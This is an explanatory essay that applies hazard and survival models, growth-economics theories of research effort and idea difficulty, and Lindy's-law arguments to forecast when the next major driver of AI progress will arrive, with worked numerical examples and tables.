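# Hazard models of when the next driver of AI progress will arrive

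## What a hazard rate is and what counts as a new driver of AI progress

A hazard model is a statistical model of the waiting time until an event. For each moment, it gives the chance that the event happens then, provided that it has not happened already. *Survival Models*, a chapter of Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, lists age at marriage, the interval between births and how long people stay in a job among the things demographers study this way. The same mathematics works for discoveries, including those that have advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

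Progress in AI has come from a succession of main sources. Around 2010 the main source was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and companies then trained Transformers on more and more text. From 2024 companies also trained these models to reason through problems step by step. Over the same years the number of AI researchers and the money behind them grew enormously. This raises the question of whether doubling research effort makes the next main source of progress come sooner, and by how much. More researchers can try more ideas in a year, but earlier researchers have probably used up the easy ones, so each remaining idea may take more work to find.

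### Drivers and transitions

A driver of AI progress is the method or input that accounts for most gains in frontier capability during a period, where "frontier" means the most capable systems at the time. A transition is the arrival of a new driver, which forecasters treat as an event with a date.

Pretraining at scale is the clearest example of a driver. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the essay credits much of the company's progress to "doing more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales".

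The next driver was reasoning training. A pretrained model attempts problems with checkable answers, writing out a long chain of intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning training needs a pretrained model to start from, which shows that a new driver can build on an old one instead of replacing it.

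Most new ideas in AI are not new drivers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates "shifting the curve" from "shifting the paradigm". The curve relates what a company spends on training to how well the resulting model performs. Suppose a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of some set of coding tasks. An improvement that makes training twice as efficient shifts the curve, so a $5 million model can solve the same 40%, but the company still improves its models by scaling up the same thing as before. Amodei reports that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, many by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and occasionally one by about 10. A paradigm shift changes what the company scales, or adds a new kind of scaling to the training process.

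So the size of an improvement does not determine whether it is a new driver. A tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency is very large, but it is an improvement within an existing driver. Reasoning training was a new driver because it had its own scaling curve, and every company was near the bottom of it. When Amodei wrote, reasoning training was still a small part of every company's spending, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough to bring huge gains.

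Transitions are harder to date than the definition suggests, because a forecaster could use either the invention or the point where the gains arrived. Astral Codex Ten's May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that five years passed between the invention of the Transformer and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Either dating rule works if the forecaster applies it to every event on the list, but the two rules produce different waits. The choice of events is also disputed. The essay lists the 2022 training of chatbots on human feedback as a separate landmark discovery, while Amodei includes such training in the pretraining era.

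### The hazard rate and the survival function

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance per unit of time that a transition happens at time t, given that it has not happened before then. More precisely, it is the probability, with the same condition, that the transition happens in a short interval starting at t, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as that length goes to zero.

A hazard is a rate, so it can be larger than one. A hazard of 2 a year means that the average wait is six months. A hazard of 0.2 a year gives an 18% chance of an arrival within the year, rather than 20%, for a reason the next formula shows.

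The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has still not happened by time t. The name comes from the study of mortality, where survival has its ordinary meaning. It follows from the hazard rate:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

To see why, cut the period from 0 to t into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice of length du without an event is 1 − h(u)·du, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the slices get thinner, the product approaches the exponential of minus the cumulative hazard, which is the integral in the formula.

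Take a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, a number chosen purely for illustration. The survival function is then S(t) = exp(−0.2t).

- The mean wait is 1/0.2, or 5 years.
- The median wait, by which there is an even chance that the event has happened, is ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years.
- The chance of an arrival within 2 years is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%.

The mean is longer than the median because a few waits are very long. In this example, 37% of waits exceed the five-year mean and 14% exceed ten years. An average of one arrival every five years is therefore compatible with an arrival next year or with none for a decade, which makes a short record of transitions hard to interpret.

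### What past waits can teach a forecaster

The survival formula covers the wait for a single transition. For a history with several transitions, a forecaster also needs a model of how one wait relates to the next, and the choice of model determines what the forecaster can learn from the past.

The simplest hazard model is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently and the hazard rate is constant. This process is memoryless, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* illustrates with a passenger who has waited 15 minutes for a bus. If the bus comes exactly every 16 minutes, it is at most a minute away. If the bus often breaks down, the rest of the wait will probably be very long. If arrivals are memoryless, the remaining wait has the same distribution as it had at the start.

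Under this model, the forecast depends only on the number of transitions and the length of the record. Two transitions in ten years suggest a rate of 0.2 a year whether they came nine years apart or nine weeks apart. But the process is memoryless only for a forecaster who already knows the rate. A forecaster who has to estimate it should treat a long period without a transition as evidence that the rate is low, and forecast a longer wait.

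A Poisson process can also have a changing rate. Events still arrive independently of one another, but the hazard rises or falls over time for outside reasons, such as a growing research budget. Old waits are then a poor guide to the next one unless the forecaster knows how the rate has changed since. LibreTexts' *Non-homogeneous Poisson Processes* shows that any such process is a constant-rate process on a stretched time scale. To correct for the changing rate, the forecaster has to find a clock that runs fast when the hazard is high and slow when it is low, so that events arrive at a steady rate on that clock.

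If the hazard is proportional to research effort, accumulated effort is the right measure of time. Suppose effort doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 8 in the fourth. The first three years contain 7 units in total, so the fourth year alone offers more opportunity for a discovery than the first three combined. A fourth year without a discovery is therefore much more surprising than a first year without one. This "effort clock" is reliable only if a unit of effort has the same chance of producing a discovery in every year.

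In a renewal process, each wait is an independent draw from the same distribution. That distribution can have any shape, so the process need not be memoryless. The process "probabilistically starts over" at each arrival (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Renewal Processes*), so the hazard depends only on the time since the last event. Both the punctual bus and the unreliable one fit this description.

A renewal pattern in AI is plausible. Astral Codex Ten argues that new paradigms have been useful when an old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently, and that laboratories will not risk pursuing new ones while the current one still works. If that is right, the hazard should be low just after a transition and rise as the current driver runs out. A forecaster would collect past waits, look at their spread, and ask how long the present wait has lasted. But in a renewal process, the tenth wait has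 the same distribution as the first, however many researchers have joined in the meantime. Using this model therefore means assuming, before looking at any data, that extra effort makes no lasting difference or that something else exactly offsets it.

### Effort against difficulty

To ask about effort directly, the hazard has to depend on it. A compact way to write this is

h = κ · E^a · A^(−β)

E is research effort, which combines researchers, computing power for experiments, and the work that AI systems now contribute into one quantity. The exponent a is the effort elasticity, the percentage rise in the hazard from a 1% rise in effort with difficulty held fixed. If a is 1, doubling effort doubles the hazard, and a mean wait of 5 years drops to 2.5. If a is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies the hazard by about 1.41, and the mean wait drops to about 3.5 years. If a is 0, extra effort doesn't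 change the hazard.

A good reason to expect a value below 1 is that researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) includes this congestion in its economic model of research firms. In the model, each additional firm lowers the discovery rate of the others, so the total rate rises less than proportionally with the number of firms.

A is the level the field has already reached, which can be measured in several ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, and estimates that it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That figure includes improvements within drivers as well as any contribution from new ones, so anyone using it to measure A has to decide whether improvements within drivers also make the next driver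 harder to find.

The difficulty exponent β describes how fast the hazard falls as A rises. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, past advances don't affect the hazard, and the model becomes a Poisson process whose rate follows effort. The model also allows a negative β, which would mean that each advance makes the next one easier, for instance because better AI tools suggest new methods. If β is not zero, the model is not strictly a Poisson process, because each transition changes the rate at which the next one arrives.

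The last symbol, κ, is a constant that sets the overall scale. Its value depends on the units of E and A and on everything about the field that the other symbols don't represent.

The form comes from growth economics, where the same expression gives the growth rate of technology instead of the arrival rate of discoveries, as *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains. The step size s, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which one transition raises A, links the two rates. If transitions arrive at rate h, the logarithm of A grows at an average rate of s·h.

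The returns ratio, r = a/β, determines how much effort must grow to restore the hazard after a transition. Suppose β is positive and a transition raises A tenfold, which lowers the hazard. To bring the hazard back to its earlier level, effort must grow tenfold if r is 1, a little over threefold if r is 2, and a hundredfold if r is 0.5.

The growth rate of effort matters just as much. The hazard changes at the rate a·g_E − β·g_A, where g_E and g_A are the growth rates of effort and of the level reached. If the first term is larger, transitions become more frequent over time. If the second is larger, they become less frequent, even though the field keeps growing. If the two are about equal, the hazard stays roughly constant, and knowing about research budgets would add little to a forecast. Astral Codex Ten holds that this last case describes science in general, because fields attract more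 researchers as ideas get harder, but expects AI to go faster because its workforce has grown so quickly.

The table shows how much a forecast depends on how the hazard changes over time. All three cases start from a hazard of 0.2 a year, which doubles every five years in the first, stays constant in the second, and halves every five years in the third.

| | Median wait | Arrival within 2 years | Arrival within 10 years | No arrival ever |
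|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort wins | 2.8 years | 37% | 99% | 0% |
| Rough balance | 3.5 years | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| Difficulty wins | 4.7 years | 29% | 66% | 24% |

The result in the last column is possible because a hazard that falls fast enough adds up to a finite total over all future time, which leaves some probability that the driver never arrives. Rodríguez makes the same point about marriage, since some people never marry. The mean wait then does not exist, although the median still can. The three cases differ by only eight percentage points over two years but by 33 over ten, so a forecaster with a short horizon mainly needs to get the current hazard right.

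## Theories of how research effort changes the rate of discovery

Economists have studied the balance between research effort and the difficulty of discovery since around 1990, because in their models it determines how fast living standards can rise. Those models cover whole economies, where thousands of products improve at once, and a transition in AI is much rarer than a patent. But each model includes a rule for how often researchers make discoveries, which a forecaster can apply to AI.

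### Discovery in proportion to effort

In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, a firm that invents a better version of a product takes over the market until a rival invents a still better one. Inventions arrive as a Poisson process, at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. In terms of the hazard equation, a is 1 and β is 0, so doubling the number of researchers halves the average wait for the next invention, however many have already been made.

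In the model, every invention raises productivity by the same percentage, so productivity growth is also proportional to the number of researchers. This prediction fits the evidence poorly. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth*, a review of such models, that a steadily growing population would make the economic growth rate rise exponentially, which did not happen in the twentieth century. Kortum (1997) reports in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that US research employment rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

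Duplicated work, which makes *a* less than 1, could explain part of this. But if *a* were 0.5, a sixfold rise in effort should still have raised the discovery rate about 2.4 times. The rate would have stayed flat only if *a* were zero, meaning that the extra researchers contributed nothing. More plausibly, something else was pushing the rate down.

Patents are only a rough measure of discovery. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version of the same work, counts only inventions whose owners first sought protection in the United States. The series would rise clearly if it included foreign inventions. Companies may also patent a smaller share of their inventions than they used to, although research managers' accounts do not support this.

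### Rising difficulty

Jones's 1995 model keeps the link between effort and discovery but lets past discoveries change how productive researchers are. Researchers add δ·E·A^φ to the stock of ideas A each year, where E is research effort and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ·E·A^(φ−1), so the difficulty exponent β is 1 − φ. Aghion and Howitt's model is the case where φ = 1, while Jones assumes that φ is below 1.

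When φ is between 0 and 1, old ideas make researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep A growing at a constant rate with a fixed number of researchers. If φ is 0.5 and A rises from 1 to 100, each researcher adds ten times as much to the stock per year, but this addition is only a tenth as large as before in proportion to the stock. Whether ideas have become harder to find therefore depends on whether one measures absolute or proportional additions. For AI drivers, the proportional measure is the right one if each transition multiplies A by some factor, an assumption built into the step size s.

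If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the growth rate of A settles at n/(1 − φ). If A grew faster than this, difficulty would rise faster than effort, and growth would slow until both rose at the same rate. The formula doesn't include the number of researchers or their share of the population, so moving more people into research speeds up growth only for a while. Growth then returns to its old rate, though A stays permanently higher than it would have been. These results depend on φ being below 1. Jones notes that if φ is very close to 1, the older models still describe the data reasonably well.

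Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, explains the same flat patent record with a difficulty index for each product. The discovery rate is proportional to the number of researchers divided by the index, and the index grows at μ times the discovery rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the discovery rate can hold steady only at n/μ, where the index grows as fast as the number of researchers. This steady rate depends on μ, which Segerstrom assumes rather than derives.

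Chol-Won Li (1998), in a comment also titled *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, objects that this index rises even when research keeps failing. Under the index, ten years of work without a discovery would make the next discovery harder, but failures are a result of difficulty, not a cause of it. Li instead makes difficulty depend only on past successes, as the hazard equation does by using A. The discovery rate still settles at a level proportional to n, but larger steps now lower that level.

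Li also shows that rising difficulty alone does not prevent a larger research workforce from making discovery permanently faster. In that version of the model, researchers in one industry also learn from progress in all the others, and if this helps them enough, it cancels the rising difficulty completely. So β measures a net effect, and it is positive only if easy ideas run out faster than new knowledge and tools open up others.

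Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others explained flat growth without assuming that ideas get harder to find. In their models, a larger population also develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Jones shows that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, each product gets more researchers over time and growth accelerates again. The equivalent in AI would be if all new researchers worked on new applications, so that no more people than before were looking for the next driver.

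### When only a new best counts

Kortum derives the rising difficulty of discovery from the mathematics of record-breaking. Suppose that every idea is a random draw from a fixed pool of possible techniques, and that only an idea better than all earlier ones counts as a discovery. The second draw is a record with probability 1/2, and the I-th draw with probability 1/I, because each of the first I draws is equally likely to be the best. This is true for any continuous distribution of quality, because only the ranking matters.

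If the number of draws per year is proportional to research effort E(t), the number of draws so far is proportional to accumulated effort, C(t). The hazard is the rate of draws multiplied by the chance that a draw is a record. Once the number of draws is large, this gives

h(t) = E(t) / C(t)

If research effort is constant at E, cumulative effort C(t) is E·t and the hazard is 1/t, which is 0.1 per year after ten years and 0.02 per year after fifty. Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last, implies a hazard of the same form.

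If effort grows at a steady rate g, most of the research ever done is recent. Accumulated effort approaches E/g, so the hazard settles at g regardless of how many researchers the field has. If effort doubles every year, g is ln(2), or 0.69, and a record arrives every 1.4 years on average.

The number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. Kortum gives the expected number after I draws as approximately ln(I) + 0.577, so a thousand draws yield about 7.5 records and a million yield about 14.4. Each doubling of accumulated effort therefore adds 0.69 of a record on average, however long the doubling takes.

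The record-breaking model also clarifies Li's objection to Segerstrom. Failed research does not make the next discovery harder, because it leaves the pool unchanged. But a forecaster who sees only the dates of past records does not know how good the current best technique is compared with the rest of the pool. A long run of failures is evidence that the current best is very good, so this forecaster should lower their estimate of the hazard as failed research accumulates. Someone who knew the pool and the current best would keep the hazard per draw constant until the next record.

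Records become harder to find in the record-breaking model because it assumes that researchers draw from a fixed pool. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, shows that if each discovery instead raises the quality of the whole pool in proportion, a constant number of researchers finds improvements at a constant rate forever. The justification for this alternative is that researchers learn from each advance where to look next and stop considering techniques it has made obsolete. The record-breaking model also assumes that draws are independent, which is false if researchers all copy the same few ideas.

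Many records beat the old best by too little to count as a new driver. How often a large improvement arrives depends on how quality is distributed across the pool of ideas. Kortum has to assume a Pareto distribution to get steady productivity growth. In this distribution, the chance that an idea exceeds a given quality falls as a power of that quality, so the typical percentage improvement is the same at every level. If the exponent is 2, one record in nine is at least a threefold improvement. With effort doubling every year, such records arrive at a rate of about 0.08 a year, a mean wait of 13 years, compared with 1.4 years for records of any size. Kortum notes that estimates from industrial productivity correspond to an exponent above 10, at which threefold records would hardly ever happen.

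Large steps are less likely when the distribution of idea quality has thinner tails. If quality follows an exponential distribution, records come just as often as with fatter tails, but each adds a similar absolute amount, so the percentage gains shrink towards zero. Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that even a thin-tailed distribution can support steady percentage growth, provided that researchers can evaluate enormous numbers of combinations.

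### Why the growth of effort matters more than its level

The general hazard equation, h = κ·E^a·A^(−β), leads to a similar result. The derivation here is a simple averaging argument and does not come from any of these papers. It takes the growth rate of the hazard, a·g − β·g_A, and replaces g_A, the growth rate of the level reached, with its average value, s·h:

d ln h/dt = a·g − β·s·h

If h is low, the first term is larger and the hazard rises. If h is high, frequent transitions make the next one harder, and it falls. It settles where the terms are equal:

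h* = r·g/s

The record-breaking result is the special case of a Pareto pool with exponent θ, where a is 1, β is θ and the average step is 1/θ, so h* equals g. Multiplying h* by s gives r·g, the long-run growth rate of ln A, which matches Jones's n/(1 − φ) when a is 1. The step size does not affect that growth rate, only whether the same progress comes as a few large transitions or many small ones.

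Neither κ nor the level of E appears in h*, so two fields with the same r, g and s have the same lasting hazard even if one has a thousand times as many researchers. The larger field has reached a higher A, where ideas are harder to find.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate a model of AI research with a = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.386. A value of a above 1 would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way, the opposite of what duplication predicts. If effort doubles every year and each transition raises A tenfold, then h* is 1.386 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about 0.42 a year, and the mean wait is 2.4 years.

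The mean wait changes a great deal with the growth of effort and with r. The table gives it in years, for tenfold steps.

| Effort doubles every | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.386 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 years | 26.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

A one-off doubling of effort, on top of the yearly growth, has a much smaller effect. It initially multiplies the hazard by 2^a, or 2.6 in this example. But faster discovery means that ideas become harder to find sooner, so under the averaging equation the hazard is only about 30% above its old path after one year and 10% above it after two. In a field where effort doubles every year anyway, the extra doubling has the same effect as starting a year ahead, so later transitions come about a year earlier but no more often.

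If effort grows half as fast, the long-run hazard also halves, and the mean wait rises to 4.8 years. If effort stops growing and the number of researchers stays constant, the slowdown takes longer to appear. From a hazard of 0.42, the next transition still takes 2.4 years on average. But that transition makes the following one about ten times harder to find, and with no growth in effort to compensate, the mean wait rises to about 25 years.

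In Jones's and Kortum's models, long-run growth in research effort comes from population growth. Effort in AI has grown much faster than that because people and money have moved in from elsewhere, which cannot continue indefinitely. If the growth of effort fell to 2% a year and nothing else changed, the mean wait for the next driver would eventually be about 80 years. A forecast for the next decade depends mainly on how long the present growth can last.

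The settled hazard is an average, and with steps this large the actual hazard varies widely around it. Each transition cuts the hazard about tenfold, and growing effort then multiplies it by 2.6 a year. If the hazard starts at 0.07 just after a transition, the mean wait is close to 2.4 years, and the chance of another transition is 11% within one year and 97% within four. With a constant hazard of 0.42, those chances would be 34% and 81%. So if difficulty works this way, waits should be more regular than in a Poisson process with a constant rate. A forecaster who used the average hazard immediately after a transition would expect the next one too early.

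So far, the model has taken the growth of effort as given. If AI systems carry out the research, effort also rises with A. Li and colleagues consider the extreme case of full automation, where effort is proportional to A. The hazard then varies as A^(a−β), or A^0.39 with the same numbers, so a tenfold step multiplies it by about 2.5 instead of cutting it tenfold, and the rate of transitions never settles. If r is above 1, transitions accelerate until infinitely many happen in a finite time. This cannot happen if r is 1 or less.

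The model stops making sense when the number of transitions becomes infinite, and Li and colleagues do not offer their numbers as forecasts. They prove that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research keeps the number finite, although growth can still be extremely fast. The same value of r can therefore imply a steady, falling or explosive hazard, depending on whether research effort grows independently of A, stops growing, or grows with A.

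### Radical and incremental innovation

AI researchers spend much of their effort improving the current driver, so their total number is a poor measure of the effort that goes into finding the next one. That effort can shrink even as the number of researchers grows. Models with two kinds of innovation are meant to explain how research firms divide their effort.

In *Interaction of Drastic and Incremental Innovations*, some firms create new technologies and others adopt and refine them. When a future drastic innovation is more likely, firms are less inclined to attempt one now, presumably because a successor would soon make theirs obsolete, and more inclined to refine existing technology. More refinement in turn weakens the incentive to replace that technology. The model can have more than one equilibrium, so two otherwise identical industries could devote different shares of their research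 to drastic innovation. In *Innovation by entrants and incumbents*, established firms improve their own products and newcomers try to replace them.

Li (2001), in *Science, Diminishing Returns and Long Waves*, links the two kinds of innovation more closely. A scientific breakthrough makes engineers more productive, and they develop a series of new products. The returns to this work gradually diminish, so it slows until the next breakthrough. In Li's 1998 working paper of nearly the same title, each breakthrough also makes the next one harder to find, but the technology engineers develop in between makes it easier, for instance by giving scientists better instruments. Skilled workers move from engineering into science as engineering pays less.

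The hazard of a breakthrough is therefore low just after the last one and rises as the current technology nears its limits. Astral Codex Ten predicts this pattern in AI. In Li's model, however, breakthroughs keep arriving indefinitely even though the number of skilled workers is fixed. This is because Li chose exponents that let the technology accumulated after a breakthrough exactly offset the difficulty that the breakthrough added. If technology helped scientists less, a fixed workforce would find breakthroughs more and more slowly, as in Kortum's model.

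Li finds that subsidies for technological research create a trade-off between growth now and the long-run trend, because both kinds of research draw on the same skilled workers. For AI, this implies that a boom in spending on the current driver could delay the next one. The boom could also bring the next one closer, if the current driver produces the tools for finding it. Li's model contains both effects, and their relative size has to be estimated from data.

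Other models of this type produce waves of growth in different ways. In Dowling's *Is the Long Wave Getting Shorter?*, entrepreneurs choose between innovating within the leading technology and searching for a new one. Cheng and Dinopoulos's *A multisectoral general equilibrium model of Schumpeterian growth and fluctuations* (1996) builds on their earlier work, in which workers move into research when its expected returns are high and back into production when they are not. Li doubts that such moves could cause large swings in a whole economy, since research employs only 2 or 3% of the workforce. This objection is weaker for AI research, because a few companies can redirect much of the field's effort within a year.

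Waves of this kind can occur even if breakthroughs themselves do not cluster. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003) traces this distinction to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought a single radical innovation could set off a swarm of imitations and improvements. Many later researchers instead tested whether unrelated radical innovations cluster in time. Counting both breakthroughs and improvements as transitions would therefore show clusters even if the breakthroughs were evenly spaced.

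### When AI guides the search

AI can also change the order in which researchers try ideas. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model a scientist who has a vast list of candidates, such as potential drug molecules, and must pay to test each one. A predictive model estimates each candidate's chance of success. The scientist starts with the most promising and works down the list until one succeeds or the next test would cost more than it is worth. The estimated chances, in this order, form a hazard function over the number of tests instead of time.

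Better predictions can raise the chance of a discovery without more tests. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of success as far as anyone can tell. Three tests then have a 27% chance of at least one success. Now suppose an AI model correctly estimates the chances at 40%, 20% and 10% for the best three candidates and a little over 4% for each of the other seven. The average is still 10%, but testing the best three now gives a 57% chance of at least one success. If a test costs 15% of the value of a success, a scientist without the AI model would run no tests, while a scientist with it would run the first two.

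Better predictions also make the hazard fall faster. If the first three tests fail, the remaining candidates are less than half as promising as they would have seemed without AI. Much of the gain therefore comes early, and the hazard stays higher only if predictions keep improving or there are new candidates to rank. Agrawal and colleagues discuss the first possibility in an extension of the model, where a scientist can test unpromising candidates to gather data that improves later predictions.

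Agrawal and colleagues assume a fixed list of candidates because they think this describes current uses of AI in science. This assumption may fit improvements within a driver, such as a search over known training settings, better than the search for a new driver, which could lie outside any existing list. Testing is also a bottleneck in the model, since more good hypotheses help little if laboratories cannot test them. The paper concludes that the gains from AI may depend on large investments in testing capacity. In AI research, many tests are training runs, so better ideas would not remove the need for computing power.

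In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, whose model of congestion was discussed earlier, firms also choose how ambitious their research is. They make discoveries by combining existing ideas. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but bring larger advances and profits. AI helps with every combination, and proportionally more with distant ones, which should favour ambitious research. But it also helps rivals, so a successful firm loses its market sooner, which reduces the large profits that justified the risk.

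*Bridging Distant Ideas* shows that, under certain conditions, firms first aim for more radical combinations as AI takes over more research tasks, then for more incremental ones past a threshold. Knowledge can keep growing faster after that point because small discoveries arrive so often. This would still be bad news for the hazard of a new driver, because large discoveries would make up a smaller share of the rising total.

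Two 2025 models by the economist Joshua Gans predict the opposite order. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises them, Gans treats AI as a tool for filling gaps between things scientists already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in familiar territory, so scientists do more incremental research, and only very capable AI leads them to attempt more novel work. The disagreement comes from what each model assumes AI makes easier first and how much weight it gives to competition. A forecaster who expects AI to raise the hazard of a new driver therefore needs evidence about which kind of research AI is speeding up and by how much.

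## Forecasts from elapsed time and from accumulated research

The simplest forecasts of the next driver use only the time since the last one. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made such a forecast with Lindy's law. The Transformer was nine years old, so the law gives a median wait of nine more years for a new paradigm of the same importance. For one as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years. The chance of an arrival reaches 25% after three years in the first case and five in the second.

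Alexander was answering people who think language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. They conclude that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander replies that a 25% chance of a new paradigm arriving within three to five years is too large to dismiss.

### Deriving Lindy's law

Suppose that a wait will last T years in total and that t years have passed. If the present is a random moment in the wait, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For nothing to arrive in the next s years, T must be larger than t + s, so t/T must be smaller than t/(t + s). The probability of that is simply

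P(no arrival for s more years) = t/(t + s)

With t = 9, the chance that no new driver has arrived is 9/12, or 75%, after three more years and 9/18, or 50%, after nine. With t = 16, it falls to 75% after 5.3 years. Alexander's figures are correct if the law holds. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the wait since the Transformer lasts at least another 81 years, and an infinite mean wait.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces this reasoning to the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. A visit at a random time has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the wall's life, so Gott estimated with 50% confidence that the wall would last another 2.66 to 24 years. It fell 20 years after his visit. Gott later made 95% intervals for the remaining runs of the 44 plays on Broadway the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed,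 all within their intervals.

This record is less impressive than it sounds because the intervals are so wide. For a wait that has lasted nine years, the 95% interval runs from 12 weeks to 351 years. Ord also shows that the median estimate is well calibrated even where it is clearly bad. Someone could estimate, in each year of a person's life, that the person's remaining life will equal their current age. Half of these estimates would be too low and half too high, even though the method predicts ten more years for a 10-year-old and eighty more for an 80-year-old.

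In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, Alexander defends the law as a default for people who know nothing about the process. He imagines passing a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would seem very unlikely. If the sign said ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour would seem quite likely, even to someone who had never heard of geysers. He applies the law to the trend of AI progress since 2019 and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years, though he admits he doesn't know what the underlying Pareto assumption means for AI.

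A forecaster can also reach the law from a hazard model. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and every value from zero up to some maximum K seems equally likely. Averaging the survival function over these values gives (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which approaches 1/(Kt) as the wait gets longer. The chance of surviving s more years is then t/(t + s) again. The forecaster's estimate of the hazard is 1/t, or 0.11 a year after nine years, and it falls to 0.056 if another nine pass without an arrival. The field need not have changed, since a long wait is itself evidence of a low hazard. (The record-breaking process also has a hazard of 1/t when effort is constant, but there t runs from the start of research and not from the last success.)

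Ord points out that this derivation works only if the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster who is sure that the hazard is at least 0.05 a year should give little weight to waits of a century.

The median also depends on which version of the law one uses. Benoît Mandelbrot, who named it, said that the *average* remaining life equals the present age. If so, the chance of no arrival in the next s years, after a wait of t years, is the square of t/(t + s), and the median for a nine-year wait is only 3.7 years. Nassim Taleb has suggested a mechanism in which something's robustness drifts at random and its life ends when robustness hits a minimum. The median remaining life is then three times the present age, or 27 years. A forecaster with no theory of why paradigms end has little basis for choosing between 3.7, 9 and 27 years.

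The choice of starting event matters even more. Alexander counts from the Transformer because his opponents want something equally revolutionary. But reasoning training was also a new driver, and OpenAI released o1-preview only 20 months before he wrote. If the count starts there, the law gives a median wait of 20 months and a 25% chance that the next driver arrives within seven months.

### The same calculation on an effort clock

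A forecaster of AI progress knows that far more people work on AI now than in 2017, and so isn't in the geyser-watcher's position. Ord calls Gott's argument "highly dependent on knowing exactly nothing", and the growth of research effort is an obvious piece of information to add.

One can forecast from accumulated research by treating the present as a random point in the research done between the last transition and the next, rather than a random point in time. If researchers have put in C units of effort since the last transition, the chance that the next one takes more than D further units is C/(C + D). The median forecast is that the next transition comes when researchers have done as much work again as they have since the last one.

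Suppose effort has grown at a continuous rate of 30% a year since 2017, a figure chosen for illustration. If effort was 1 unit a year in 2017, it reaches e^2.7, or 14.9 units a year, by 2026. The total over the nine years is (14.9 − 1)/0.3, or about 46 units. Adding another 46 would take 3.1 years at the 2026 rate, or 2.2 years if effort keeps growing. With continued growth, the model gives a 25% probability that the next driver arrives within 0.9 years.

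The table gives the results for other growth rates, in years from 2026.

| Growth of effort per year | 25% chance of arrival by | Median | 75% chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Alexander's case) | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Forecasting from accumulated research instead of elapsed time shortens the long waits most. At 30% growth in research effort, the wait until an arrival is 90% likely falls from 81 years to 7.5. Most of the drop in the median wait comes from growth that has already happened, since the median would still be only 3.1 years if effort stopped growing in 2026.

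Rapid growth also makes the length of the past wait almost irrelevant. If effort had grown by 30% a year since 2010, the median wait for an advance as important as deep learning would be 2.3 years, barely longer than for one as important as the Transformer. Most of the research is recent in both cases, so doing as much again takes about one doubling time of effort. Similarly, Ord proves that if the hazard grows as a power of time and its scale is unknown, things that have lasted longer still have longer expected futures, but that this effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially.

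These forecasts assume that every researcher-year is equally productive. If duplicated work lowered the effort elasticity to 0.5, effort growing at 30% a year would raise the hazard by only 15% a year, and the median would rise from 2.2 to 3.7 years. Rising difficulty would lengthen the wait further, and difficulty might have risen because nine years of improvements to the current driver used up ideas that could have led to a new one. If difficulty rose exactly as fast as effort, the hazard would be constant and the median would return to nine years.

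Alexander thinks growing fields usually come close to this offset, but he expects AI to exceed it because its workforce is growing unusually fast. AI systems will also soon add to that workforce, so he calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound".

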